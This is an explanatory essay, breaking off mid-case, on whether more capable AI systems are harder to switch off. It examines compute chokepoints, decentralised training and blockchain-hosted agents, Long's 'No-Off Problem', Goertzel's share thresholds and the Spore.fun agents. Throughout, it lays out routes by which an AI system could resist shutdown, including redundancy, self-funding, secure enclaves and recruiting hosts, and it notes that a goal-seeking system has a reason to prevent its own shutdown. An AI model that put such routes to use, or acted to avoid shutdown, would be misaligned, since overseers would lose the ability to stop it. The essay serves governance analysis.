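# Does high capability make an AI system easier or harder to switch off?

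## What capability and resistance to being switched off mean

Switching off an AI system means ending its operation by cutting the power to its machines, closing the account it works through, or getting the people who host it to do either. This matters because people fall back on it when other safeguards fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counts the ability to halt a system as part of controlling it. Researchers disagree about what happens to that ability as AI systems improve, partly because they use the same words for different things.

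### Models, compute and the machinery around them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute (chips, plus the power and networking they need) can run the model. A system is a product built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface, content filters and web access to models such as GPT-5. An AI agent is a system with tools, such as a browser or a payment account, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision.

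Training produces a model's weights. According to Bengio and colleagues, the most expensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Running the finished model, called inference, means giving it an input and computing an output. One copy answering one person needs far less compute than training, although serving millions of people at once takes a great deal. Training and inference can therefore run in different places, on hardware with different owners, and a shutdown order that covers one may not cover the other.

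Training need not happen on a single site either. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from decentralised training, in which many independent parties contribute compute with no central coordinator. In practice, "decentralised" also covers projects that keep some central coordination but try to minimise it, and no project had eliminated it when the paper was written.

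Some systems that people call unstoppable run on blockchains. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) describes a blockchain as a digital ledger that many computers keep in common, usually with no bank, company or government in charge. While the network runs normally, nobody can change a published transaction. Anyone may join a permissionless network, but a permissioned network admits only approved members, and whoever approves them can receive a court order.

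Validators are the operators that check and confirm activity on a blockchain network, and in some AI networks they also score the work that participants submit. A validator's stake is the tokens it has locked up or that others have delegated to it, and it determines the validator's share of the voting power. The distribution of stake therefore matters more than the number of validators to anyone trying to stop a network, since a thousand validators are a weak obstacle if three of them hold most of the votes.

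A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of developer documentation for the Ethereum blockchain, compares it to a vending machine, which releases a snack in return for the right money and selection, without a shop assistant. By default nobody can delete a smart contract, not even its author, but before putting it on the network the author can add a way to stop it.

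A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes why someone might put an AI agent inside one. The TEE keeps the agent's weights, and the private keys that control its money, out of the host's reach, and the chip can prove that the agent is running the expected code. The owner can still unplug the machine, and the agent then survives only if another copy is running, or can start, somewhere else.

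### The two quantities

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks that a system can complete, given the resources it runs on. The same weights can solve harder problems with more compute at run time, so removing part of a system's compute may weaken it well before stopping it. Capability is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues call the profile of current systems "jagged", with excellent results on some tasks and failures on others that look easier. A single scale is therefore crude, and skill at keeping a server running matters more to how hard a system is to switch off than skill at olympiad geometry.

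Resistance to being switched off is the time, money and cooperation needed to stop a system when the people who keep it running object, or when there are no such people. Suppose one technician could stop a system with one command, but her employer refuses. The system's resistance is then roughly the effort of getting and enforcing a court order. If a thousand operators in forty countries would each have to drop the system, the resistance is the effort of finding and persuading enough of them. A chokepoint is a resource that a system needs and that so few parties control that acting on them stops the system.

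Neither definition includes what the system is trying to do. Sourbut's essay *Un-unpluggability* focuses on the mechanics of switching a system off and calls motives "really a separate question". The essay grew out of a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials asked whether one could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Much writing on that question concerns motive. A system pursuing a goal will often do better at it if nobody turns the system off, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown.

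Sourbut lists six mechanics. A system may gain power too fast for anyone to react, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It may have backups for every part that could fail. Other valuable things may depend on it, it may have defences, and it may copy itself or grow. Engineers deliberately pursue several of these properties. For example, they build software to survive the loss of a power supply because customers dislike outages. This doesn't require the software to want anything. In a comment under the essay, Sourbut adds that such properties can come from a system's own capability but "are not intrinsically tied" to it, because they describe the system's relation to its surroundings.

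Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that losing control of an AI system would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. A model might write long objections to its own shutdown while running on a server that any technician can halt. A smart contract may run for decades even though it has no preferences. How hard a system is to stop depends on the means of keeping it running, and its motives matter only where its own actions could make a difference.

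### What exactly one is switching off

People who talk of switching off "the AI" may mean different things. The smallest target is a single running copy of a model. Turning off a phone does not stop even that. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI risk, points out that the most powerful models people use through their phones run in corporate data centres. Someone at the data centre can stop the copy in moments, but other copies of the same model keep running.

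Shutting down every copy of a model is a larger job, and how large depends on who has the weights. If a company has kept them private, every copy runs on machines that the company owns, rents or has licensed, and it can withdraw them all. Bengio and colleagues describe the release of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, as irreversible. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already saved. Theft could put a private model in the same position, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

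Stopping a training run early prevents the model from being finished, although the partly trained weights remain on disk. If the run uses a single cluster, whoever controls that cluster can stop it. In the peer-to-peer designs that Kryś and colleagues describe, training continues if a chip is lost, because the remaining machines reorganise and accept replacements.

Hu and Rong hold that halting a smart contract without a built-in stop function takes agreement among a supermajority of validators. Shutting down the whole network would also halt the contract, but it would stop everything else running there too.

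A claim that an AI is hard to switch off means little unless we know which of these targets it refers to. For example, closing a laptop's lid stops the copy of an open-weight model running on it, but no known measure stops every copy of that model.

### Familiar systems on the two scales

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is usually available only through its developer's interface. It has high capability and fairly low resistance to being switched off, because one company controls the weights and the model runs at a small number of sites. If the company refuses to act, a government has to go to the trouble of compelling it, but the government at least knows which company to compel.

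Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models in capability. Bengio and colleagues estimated the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. A single copy of an open-weight model is very easy to switch off, but switching off every copy is extremely hard. Kryś and colleagues note, however, that running such a model at scale still takes specialised chips, typically in centralised clusters, that most people cannot afford. A government may therefore be able to stop large-scale use of a model even if it cannot erase every copy.

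The sample program in *Introduction to smart contracts* is at the low end of the capability scale. It starts with a hundred cupcakes, and all it does is sell them to anyone who pays and let its owner restock. Ethereum limits a single contract to 24 kilobytes, though programmers have ways around the limit, and no contract can look up facts outside the blockchain by itself. The cupcake program is not intelligent, but even its author cannot remove it once it is on the network.

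Hu and Rong generalise the point by separating autonomy, the degree to which an agent operates without human direction, from sovereignty, the degree to which no outsider can terminate it alone. An agent that follows rigid rules can have very little autonomy but a great deal of sovereignty if the rules execute on infrastructure that nobody can override. A highly capable agent in an ordinary cloud account has a great deal of autonomy but very little sovereignty, since the cloud provider can close the account. They attribute the difference to infrastructural hardness, their term for how strongly the technical systems an agent runs on resist being stopped by any one party.

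So a system can be high on either scale and low on the other. The two can still be correlated in practice, as height and weight are, even though they are defined separately.

### Three readings of the question

The question "Does high capability make an AI system easier or harder to switch off?" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The question can be read in three ways. It can be about existing systems, and whether the more capable ones are easier or harder to stop than the less capable ones. A survey could answer this. It can also be about the effect of added capability, and whether improving a single system while holding everything else fixed makes it harder to stop. Answering that requires something closer to an experiment. Or it can be about a designer's trade-off, and whether someone building a system can get more capability only by giving up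 resistance to being switched off, and more resistance only by giving up capability.

More capable AI systems can be easier to switch off than less capable ones, even when adding capability to any given system makes it harder to switch off. Suppose four agents are scored out of 100 for capability, and their resistance is the number of days a determined government needs to end every running copy. An upgrade then adds ten points to each agent's capability. The agents still run on the same machines, but they get better at restarting failed copies there.

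| Agent | Where it runs | Capability | Days to stop | Capability after upgrade | Days to stop after upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | One company's data centre | 90 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Birch | Three rented cloud accounts | 70 | 4 | 80 | 6 |
| Cedar | Forty volunteers' machines | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Dogwood | Thousands of home computers | 20 | 200 | 30 | 240 |

The more capable agents in the table are easier to stop, both before and after the upgrade, but each row shows that the upgrade makes an agent harder to stop. This is because where an agent runs has a large effect on its resistance, capability has a small one, and the more capable agents in this invented world happen to run in places that are easy to reach. The numbers are not evidence about real systems. They show only that a survey could find that capable systems are easy to stop without establishing whether capability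 affects how easy they are to stop.

The condition "everything else fixed" is also hard to meet. Suppose that Dogwood could not gain its ten points on home computers and had to move into a rented data centre to get them. Its days to stop might then fall from 200 to 4, even though the improvement by itself would have raised them. One observer could conclude that capability makes the agent harder to stop because it recovers better, while another could conclude that capability makes it easier to stop because it now runs in a rented data centre. The overall effect depends largely on how often gaining capability involves such a move.

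The claim that designers face a trade-off between capability and resistance to being switched off needs different evidence again. Someone choosing among these four agents would face that trade-off, but a fifth agent with a capability of 90 that took 200 days to stop would remove it. One such agent would show that high capability and high resistance can go together, whatever the pattern among the others. The lack of one is weaker evidence that they can't, because perhaps nobody has seriously tried to build it.

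The debate includes three views. The chokepoint view is that a highly capable system depends on so much compute, money and network access, controlled by so few parties, that outsiders have points at which they can stop it. The decentralisation view is that a system spread over many independent operators can be both capable and hard to stop. The third view is that capability itself helps a system stay running, and at the extreme makes it what *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls a self-sovereign agent, an AI system that pays for and maintains its own operation without continuing human involvement. The Dogwood case shows that the chokepoint view and the third view can both be right about the same system, for as long as the skills that would keep it running also make it depend on a large host.

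## The view that capability creates chokepoints

Dogwood, the invented agent, became easier to stop as it became more capable, because it could improve only by moving from thousands of home computers to a rented data centre. People who hold the chokepoint view think nearly every real system is in the same position. The strongest version of their argument has four premises.

1. Capability rises with compute. Other things equal, a system that trains and runs on more compute can do more.
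2. Compute on the largest scale takes capital, advanced chips and electric power that few parties can supply.
3. A network that funds itself by issuing tokens does not escape this, because growth gathers its stake and its funding in few hands too.
4. Where few parties control what a system needs, few parties have to act in order to stop it.

If all four claims are true, anyone who builds a more capable system must depend on fewer suppliers, and those suppliers, or whoever can give them orders, can shut the system down.

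### From more compute to fewer suppliers

There is good evidence that more compute makes AI systems more capable. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold over 13 years. Developers kept paying for more compute because it kept producing results. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error at a basic task, such as predicting the next word, falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. These laws are less reliable for predicting whether a model can do a particular job, and Sastry and colleagues add that some specialised systems do impressive work with far less compute. The link between compute and capability is therefore well supported for general-purpose models at the frontier, but less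 so for narrow tools built for one purpose.

Better chips explain only part of this growth. The computing power that a dollar buys grew by roughly 30 to 40 per cent a year, while the compute used in a leading training run quadrupled each year. Spending on such a run therefore had to roughly triple every year, which few organisations can keep up for long. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital expenditures in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion for the same four companies in the third quarter of 2026 alone. They plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year: $220 billion by Amazon, $195 to $205 billion by Google, $170 billion by Microsoft and $135 to $145 billion by Meta. Some of that pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but hardly anyone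 else could spend even a tenth of the total.

Even these companies are starting to need other people's money. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), all of them except Microsoft had negative cash flow in the third quarter, and Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. The four companies' combined market value fell by $900 billion the day after the results. Investors can slow down a developer that needs new money from them every year, though this method is slow and imprecise. Having money also doesn't guarantee compute. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

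The premise about token-funded networks has much weaker support. Such a network pays people in its own tokens for contributing hardware, and the tokens often carry votes. The argument is that larger models need larger machines, so the owners of large machines earn the most tokens and therefore the most votes. Some people who build decentralised systems accept part of this argument. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) write that under the usual way of training, "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". They warn that simply splitting standard training across unreliable machines brings back "the centralized cluster in disguise". Their own design is meant to avoid this, but they have tested it only at small scale.

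Gretzinger, in *The Chip, Not the Code*, comes closer to the premise by looking at decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members own and govern a common project through tokens. Gretzinger argues that these organisations tend either to become paralysed, because scattered owners cannot settle their disagreements, or to be captured by a small, motivated minority. Capture supports the chokepoint view because it leaves a few people whom a government could pressure, but paralysis weakens it because the owners cannot agree to shut the network down.

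### Four properties that make compute governable

Having few controllers helps a regulator only if the regulator can find them and make a difference by acting on them. Sastry and colleagues think compute meets these conditions unusually well compared with data, algorithms and skilled people, and they give four reasons.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage or cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or from outsiders. For *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI finds sites through sources such as company announcements and news reports. It then studies them using satellite images and building permits, and sometimes infers their power from visible cooling equipment. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of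 the true value. A determined builder could still put a data centre underground, and satellite images do not show which programs a data centre is running. Finding that out requires the owner's help. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

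Compute is also excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone who has read one can pass it on, which is why the United States government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

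Computing power can be measured by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second, so legislators can set legal thresholds for it. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check them. Meters built into the chips could help, but by one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the meters would take another four years to become common. Cloud companies' billing records and ordinary electricity meters are already available.

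The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto chips.

### Who could stop what along the supply chain

ASML is the most concentrated link in the AI chip supply chain and the furthest from any running model. Its chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival could not appear quickly, although some analysts think other, much less efficient methods could produce high-end chips. If ASML stopped shipping, chipmakers would struggle to add advanced capacity, but the machines they already own would keep producing chips.

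The chipmakers that buy these machines include foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC held 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. These shares cover all chips, including cheap ones for household appliances, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the advanced chips that AI needs. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the most advanced foundry work at about 90% in 2020. TSMC has also come to depend on this business. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI, supplied 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market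 Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If TSMC refused an order, the customer would get no new chips but would keep the ones it had.

Nvidia designs most of the chips for AI data centres. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, at over 90%, but that figure excludes the AI chips that Google designs for itself. Business Standard reports that Google could sell $75 billion of those in 2027, so Nvidia's position may be weaker than the older figure implies. A chip designer can refuse a sale but has no dependable way to disable chips it has already sold. Ansari counts enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature of the proposed mechanisms.

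A data-centre owner can stop a running system directly by cutting its power or network connection. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, run by Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computers in November 2026. Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The owner and the user are often different companies. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user, so either company could end the work there. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and Epoch AI warns that together they may use significant power.

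The last link is the operator, the company that runs the model and offers it to customers. It can close one customer's account or withdraw the model altogether, and its decision takes effect faster than anyone else's. Many operators rent their machines, and Sastry and colleagues say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. If an operator that rents refuses to act, the company that owns the machines can act instead.

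In this supply chain, the companies with the fewest competitors would take the longest to affect a running model. ASML has no competitor, but its refusal to sell machines could take years to affect a model already in use. A data-centre owner could stop the same model in minutes, but there are many more data-centre owners than makers of lithography machines. So although ASML's monopoly is strong evidence that somebody could slow AI development, it is poor evidence that anybody could switch off a particular system.

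### A three-part test for a chokepoint

A resource with few controllers is a chokepoint only if someone can identify the controllers, someone can compel them, and the system cannot replace them before it fails. TSMC is a good test case because its market share looks decisive.

TSMC is easy to identify because it is a large public company whose factories can't be hidden. Forcing it to comply also looks feasible. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, which shows that a government can make this industry refuse an entire country's orders. Keeping chips out of that country altogether is harder, because, as Ansari notes, export controls include no means of verifying who uses a chip after its sale or of catching shipments that go through third countries.

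Replacing TSMC would take a long time. Its advanced production lines were full in the second quarter of 2026, and it took in about $40 billion, compared with SMIC's $3 billion. According to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), China's three largest foundries together had 8.5% of the market, down from about 9.7% in 2022. Ansari believes the period in which chipmaking is concentrated enough for hardware controls is ending. Market shares don't show this yet, but they measure sales of all chips, so China could catch up in advanced chips well before its total share rose.

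Whether the replacement would come too late depends on what TSMC's refusal is meant to stop. Suppose a developer has a site as large as any in the world and then gets no new chips for a year. If the size of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will by then be more than three times that of the developer's. TSMC is plainly a chokepoint for a developer that wants to train the next leading model. But a developer that only wants to keep its present model running already has the chips it needs, and they will work for years. TSMC could refuse every order without switching that model off, so it is not a chokepoint for that purpose.

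For a model that is already running, the data centre is the better candidate for a chokepoint, but its effectiveness depends on how much power the model needs. Only a handful of data centres could host a service that needs 500 megawatts, and their owners would all know who was asking for the capacity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. At the power consumption of an H100 server, New Carlisle alone could run roughly twenty thousand such groups of chips, and many smaller sites could run one, so cutting off one host would stop a small system only until it found another.

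### Making a capable model and running a copy

The main objection to the chokepoint view is that it explains why few people can make a very capable model, but is much less convincing about why few people could keep a copy running. Training takes a vast amount of compute, but it only has to be done once, and it produces a file that can be copied.

Gretzinger, who defends the chokepoint view of training, separates three things that debates about restricting AI often conflate. Model weights can be sent as easily as any other file, training compute requires an industrial plant that governments can restrict, and the compute for running a model falls between the two in how easily it can be restricted. Gretzinger concedes that if thousands of participants in many countries run an existing model together, no state can switch it off alone. He is less careful about training, claiming that a frontier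 training run spread over the public internet "effectively does not run at all", although Kryś and colleagues describe smaller models that developers trained that way.

Sastry and colleagues make a similar concession. They write that running one copy of a model takes so little compute that finding the computers it runs on would be extremely difficult. They conclude that governments should regulate development as well as use. That is sensible, but it implies that the best opportunity to stop a dangerous model is before it is finished.

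Defenders reply that a copy is of little use without the machines to run it at scale. Kryś and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, which need specialised chips. Older figures collected by Sastry and colleagues support the argument. Nvidia estimated that 80 to 90% of machine-learning work went into running models, and Amazon's cloud business put its own share at 90%. A popular model may need thousands of chips to serve its users. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead even if decentralised methods improve, since they can adopt any method that works. These companies can also better afford the ultra-fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

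The strength of this reply depends on why one wants to stop the system. If the danger comes from a million copies working at once, for example on fraud, then taking away the large data centres removes most of it. It removes much less if one copy is enough. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen, since the design could spread widely however few people had used the model. Many cases fall between these two. An AI agent that loses a large cluster and continues on a few dozen chips is still running, but it can attempt less. A defender of the chokepoint view can reasonably claim that controlling compute limits a capable system in this way even after its weights have escaped, which is a much weaker claim than that such a system is easy to stop.

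Even this weaker claim assumes that large amounts of compute stay in large data centres. Kryś and colleagues think that a true peer-to-peer network, in which participants' machines coordinate directly, might run models with no obvious party for a government to approach. If such a network could gather enough machines from enough small owners, it would have the scale that defenders of the view expect only from large clusters, but control of the hardware would not rest with a few parties.

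## The view that decentralised systems can be both capable and hard to stop

Supporters of decentralised AI want to build a network in which many small owners supply the hardware. They accept that a capable system needs a great deal of compute, but not that a few companies must own it. They argue that if thousands of people own the compute, the system can be both very capable and hard for anyone to stop. Some also say that the two properties strengthen each other, because a better model gives more people a reason to keep it running.

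### Why builders want systems that are hard to stop

Discussions of AI safety usually treat an off switch as a safeguard, but builders of decentralised agents worry about who controls it. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed founders, developers and experts in the field about their motives. The main motives were decentralisation itself, privacy, protection from censorship and community ownership, and interviewees held to them even though language models were still unreliable as agents.

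One practical worry is that an agent that rents its model stops working when the provider bans the account or retires the model, as Hu and colleagues point out. This can happen even if the agent's owner has done nothing wrong.

The rest of the argument is political. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long calls for an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the few companies that dominate frontier AI. Long works at Pluralis Research, which develops decentralised training, so he has a stake in the answer, but his worry about concentrated power is reasonable. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he argues that if a handful of models tutored most of the world's students, the models' owners would shape what students think about politics and economics, including whether oligopolies are bad. Small countries would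 have to use models that other countries had designed and regulated.

None of these motives is to escape a justified shutdown, but a network built to withstand a censor will also withstand a safety regulator. Hu and Rong list as an open research question whether any design could distinguish legitimate from illegitimate intervention without bringing back the trusted middleman that decentralisation was meant to remove.

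### Six layers and their hardness

Hu and Rong divide a decentralised agent and everything it runs on into six layers, from the cables up.

| Layer | What it provides | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Physical network | Cables, data centres and wireless links that carry data | Telecommunications companies, under national law |
| Internet protocols | Routes around broken or blocked paths | Standards bodies write the rules and many operators carry the traffic |
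| Blockchain | Money and contracts that no single party can alter | Validators, thousands of them on a large network |
| Decentralised hardware network | Machines for rent, paid for in tokens | Many independent owners |
| TEE | Secrecy for the agent's keys, memory and weights | The chip's maker designs it and the host owns the machine |
| Agent | The model and the program that acts on its outputs | Nobody else, if only the agent has the keys |

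Each layer protects against a different threat. The blockchain, for example, stops a bank from freezing the agent's money. The TEE's secrecy is imperfect. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that hardware built in 2025 exploits physical weaknesses in these chips.

Infrastructural hardness is high when many machines in many places do the computing, the agent alone holds its keys, changing the rules takes wide agreement, and the agent can pay its own costs without relying on any one provider. Hu and Rong offer no formula for combining these conditions, so hardness can so far be used to compare arrangements but not to measure them. They write that an agent on a centralised cloud has low hardness "regardless of the AI's sophistication", and that the same agent would have high hardness with its keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and its money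 on a major blockchain.

That comparison keeps the agent the same and changes what it runs on, so it shows only that a system's capability and how hard it is to stop are independent. It doesn't show that a frontier model could run on infrastructure that is hard to shut down, or that capability itself makes a system harder to stop.

Hu and Rong also accept that several parties acting together might stop an agent that none of them could stop alone, and that an agent's need for money gives outsiders some influence over it.

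### Long's case for a model with no off switch

Long's position paper proposes "protocol learning", in which people around the world contribute compute to train a model and receive part-ownership in return. He thinks such a network could produce more capable models than any company could and would be very hard to stop, but would still reduce the overall risk from frontier AI.

On this view, people will contribute far more computing power to a decentralised system if they are paid. Volunteers alone can't supply enough. Folding@home, which borrows idle computers for medical research, peaked in March 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion operations per second) from over two million devices. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could provide about 350 exaFLOPS. By contrast, Bitcoin mining, in which people earn coins by running specialised machines, used about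 17 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what Meta's chips would use.

The Bitcoin comparison is weaker than it looks. Companies have kept building data centres, and the site at New Carlisle alone now has more than four times the power of the Meta purchase. Long compares watts rather than computing speed because mining machines can't train a model. Mining machines also barely need to communicate, whereas machines that train a model together exchange data constantly. Bitcoin is good evidence that payment can attract hardware and electricity on an enormous scale, but using them to train a frontier model is a separate problem. Long concedes that no system had yet shown all the necessary properties at once on models above 100 billion parameters.

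He adds that part-ownership is worth something only if nobody can copy the whole model. Otherwise someone would run the finished weights more cheaply in a data centre and leave the contributors with nothing. So each participant would hold only a piece of the model, and extracting the whole would have to take more compute than training it again. Users would need credentials from the network to run it.

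Long believes risk would fall largely because of this property. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an ordinary open-weight model, but changing the model in his network would take the agreement of many participants. The training data and methods would be public, so nobody could secretly plant harmful behaviour. Companies and countries would have less reason to race one another if they could get a better model by cooperating.

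Knowing what went into a model does not tell you everything it will do, so Long is too optimistic in writing that public training would remove all risk from hidden dangerous behaviour, including behaviour that nobody intended.

Long is much less sanguine about stopping such a system. The model keeps operating for as long as enough of the network stays online to hold it, which he calls the No-Off Problem. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but Long writes that stopping a decentralised model requires all participants to withdraw their machines within a short time. Participants earn money from the model, so the better it performs, the more they lose by leaving and the more newcomers gain by joining. In this case, greater capability does make the model harder to switch off. A persuasive enough model might even recruit participants itself.

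"All participants" overstates how many would have to leave, though. If a network cut a model into 100 pieces and stored each piece with 20 participants, the model would stop if the 20 holding any one piece left before anyone made a new copy, even if the rest of the 2,000 stayed. Finding those 20 in time might be very difficult, but the task is a hundred times smaller than the one Long describes.

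He does suggest one way to stop a dangerous training run in an emergency. If the network checks contributions only occasionally and penalises cheats by taking their deposits, outsiders could ruin the run by deliberately submitting bad work and accepting the losses. Perfect checking would prevent this and might leave only physical measures, such as disrupting communications. So a network that became better at excluding saboteurs would also become harder to stop.

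Long's reasons for thinking that his proposal lowers the overall risk mostly concern misuse, secrecy and concentrated power, whereas the No-Off Problem concerns a model that has gone wrong and needs to be stopped. He calls this problem the most significant long-term risk of his proposal but never weighs it against the benefits. Readers who think the world will probably never need to stop such a model can accept his conclusion, but he gives other readers little reason to accept it.

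### Goertzel's whole that no part can match

Ben Goertzel, a leading figure at the decentralised AI project SingularityNET, has a different proposal for making a network capable without letting anyone take that capability from it. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), he argues that calls to pause AI development assume that advanced AI will need huge, visible data centres. He designed his own system, Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning, to run on scattered, ordinary machines. If it reached human-level ability, there would be no obvious site to monitor. That is a big "if", because by his own account Hyperon has yet to outperform the leading language models.

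Goertzel then asks what would prevent someone from copying part of the network and using it to do harm. His answer, set out at length in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, is "super-additivity", meaning that the whole network should be able to do things that no part small enough to steal can do. He looks for this in inference control, the part of a reasoning system that chooses which step to take next. There are usually too many possible steps to try them all, so the system has to learn which ones tend to work. A network that has learned this from biology, finance and many other fields should choose better than a fragment that knows only one field.

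That alone wouldn't stop a thief from copying what the network had learned. Goertzel therefore proposes splitting this knowledge into encrypted shares and spreading them across many machines, so that no machine ever holds all of it. The machines would jointly compute only the next step. Because this is slow, most of the reasoning would run normally, and only the most valuable choices would be protected this way.

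He acknowledges gaps in the protection. Someone could train an imitation by watching the network's outputs for long enough, and a single carelessly kept log file could expose everything. The protection would be incomplete while the network was new, and he has only begun to work out the mathematics. An authorised group could also ask the network to do something harmful.

A bigger gap in this view is that making a system harder to steal can make it easier to shut down. Suppose 100 machines hold shares of the system and any 60 of them can compute the next step. A thief has to corrupt 60 machines, while someone who wants to stop the computation has to disable 41, leaving only 59. If the designers require 90 machines instead, the thief has to corrupt 90, but disabling 11 is enough to stop the computation. With *n* machines and a threshold of *t*, theft takes *t* machines and stopping takes *n*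 − *t* + 1, so raising the threshold makes the system harder to steal and easier to stop.

The network could reduce this problem by issuing new shares to replacement machines. Stopping the protected part would also leave ordinary reasoning running elsewhere, so the system would become less capable but keep running. Still, if the most dangerous abilities require the whole network, an outsider could remove them by disabling a fraction of it. Goertzel's argument supports the idea that a decentralised system can be highly capable and hard to copy, but gives much less support to the idea that such a capability would be hard to interrupt.

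### The weakest-layer rule

As both examples illustrate, a system that needs every one of its layers is only as hard to stop as the weakest layer. Spare providers strengthen their layer because an opponent has to remove enough of them that the layer no longer works.

Suppose an agent needs a machine to run on and a model to consult. Any of 50 hosts could supply the machine, but only one company supplies the model, and it takes a day to make each host or company withdraw. Removing all the hosts would take 50 days, but removing the model company would stop the agent in one. Adding another 950 hosts would not change that, whereas adding a second model company would double the time to two days.

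The spare hosts have to be independent of one another. Fifty hosts that rent space in the same building count as one if the landlord can evict them together. The agent must also be able to switch hosts before it fails.

It follows that each additional thing a system needs may make it easier to stop, and can never make it harder. This helps to explain why simple programs are among the hardest to stop. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' money to hide who paid whom. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) use it to show how little punishing a program's makers may achieve. A court sentenced its co-founder, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024, and the program kept running. Sanctions did cut its use sharply, because companies that stood between it and its users complied. But the program itself needs hardly anything beyond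 the blockchain, which has thousands of validators. An AI agent also needs a model, a machine powerful enough to run it, and usually some way of reaching people. Anyone who holds the decentralisation view has to show that each of these extra layers can have enough independent providers.

### Spore.fun, Truth Terminal and Freysa

Spore.fun is the most ambitious attempt of the three. It began in December 2024 as an experiment to test whether AI agents could evolve by competing for money. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed it for four months. Each agent ran in a TEE on Phala, a decentralised hardware network. It launched its own cryptocurrency token, promoted the token on X, and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent created offspring with slightly different settings. If the token didn't reach that target within a set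 period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to shut itself down.

Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* calls this a near-maximal case of sovereignty, since not even the developers could terminate an agent or access its keys. But by 18 May 2025, the original agent's 13 descendants, spread over four further generations, were all dead. Only the original survived, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Automated traders had begun buying up a new agent's token as soon as it launched, which deprived the agent of the money it needed. A hastily written patch then changed how the second generation launched tokens, which suggests that people could still alter the code that later agents ran.

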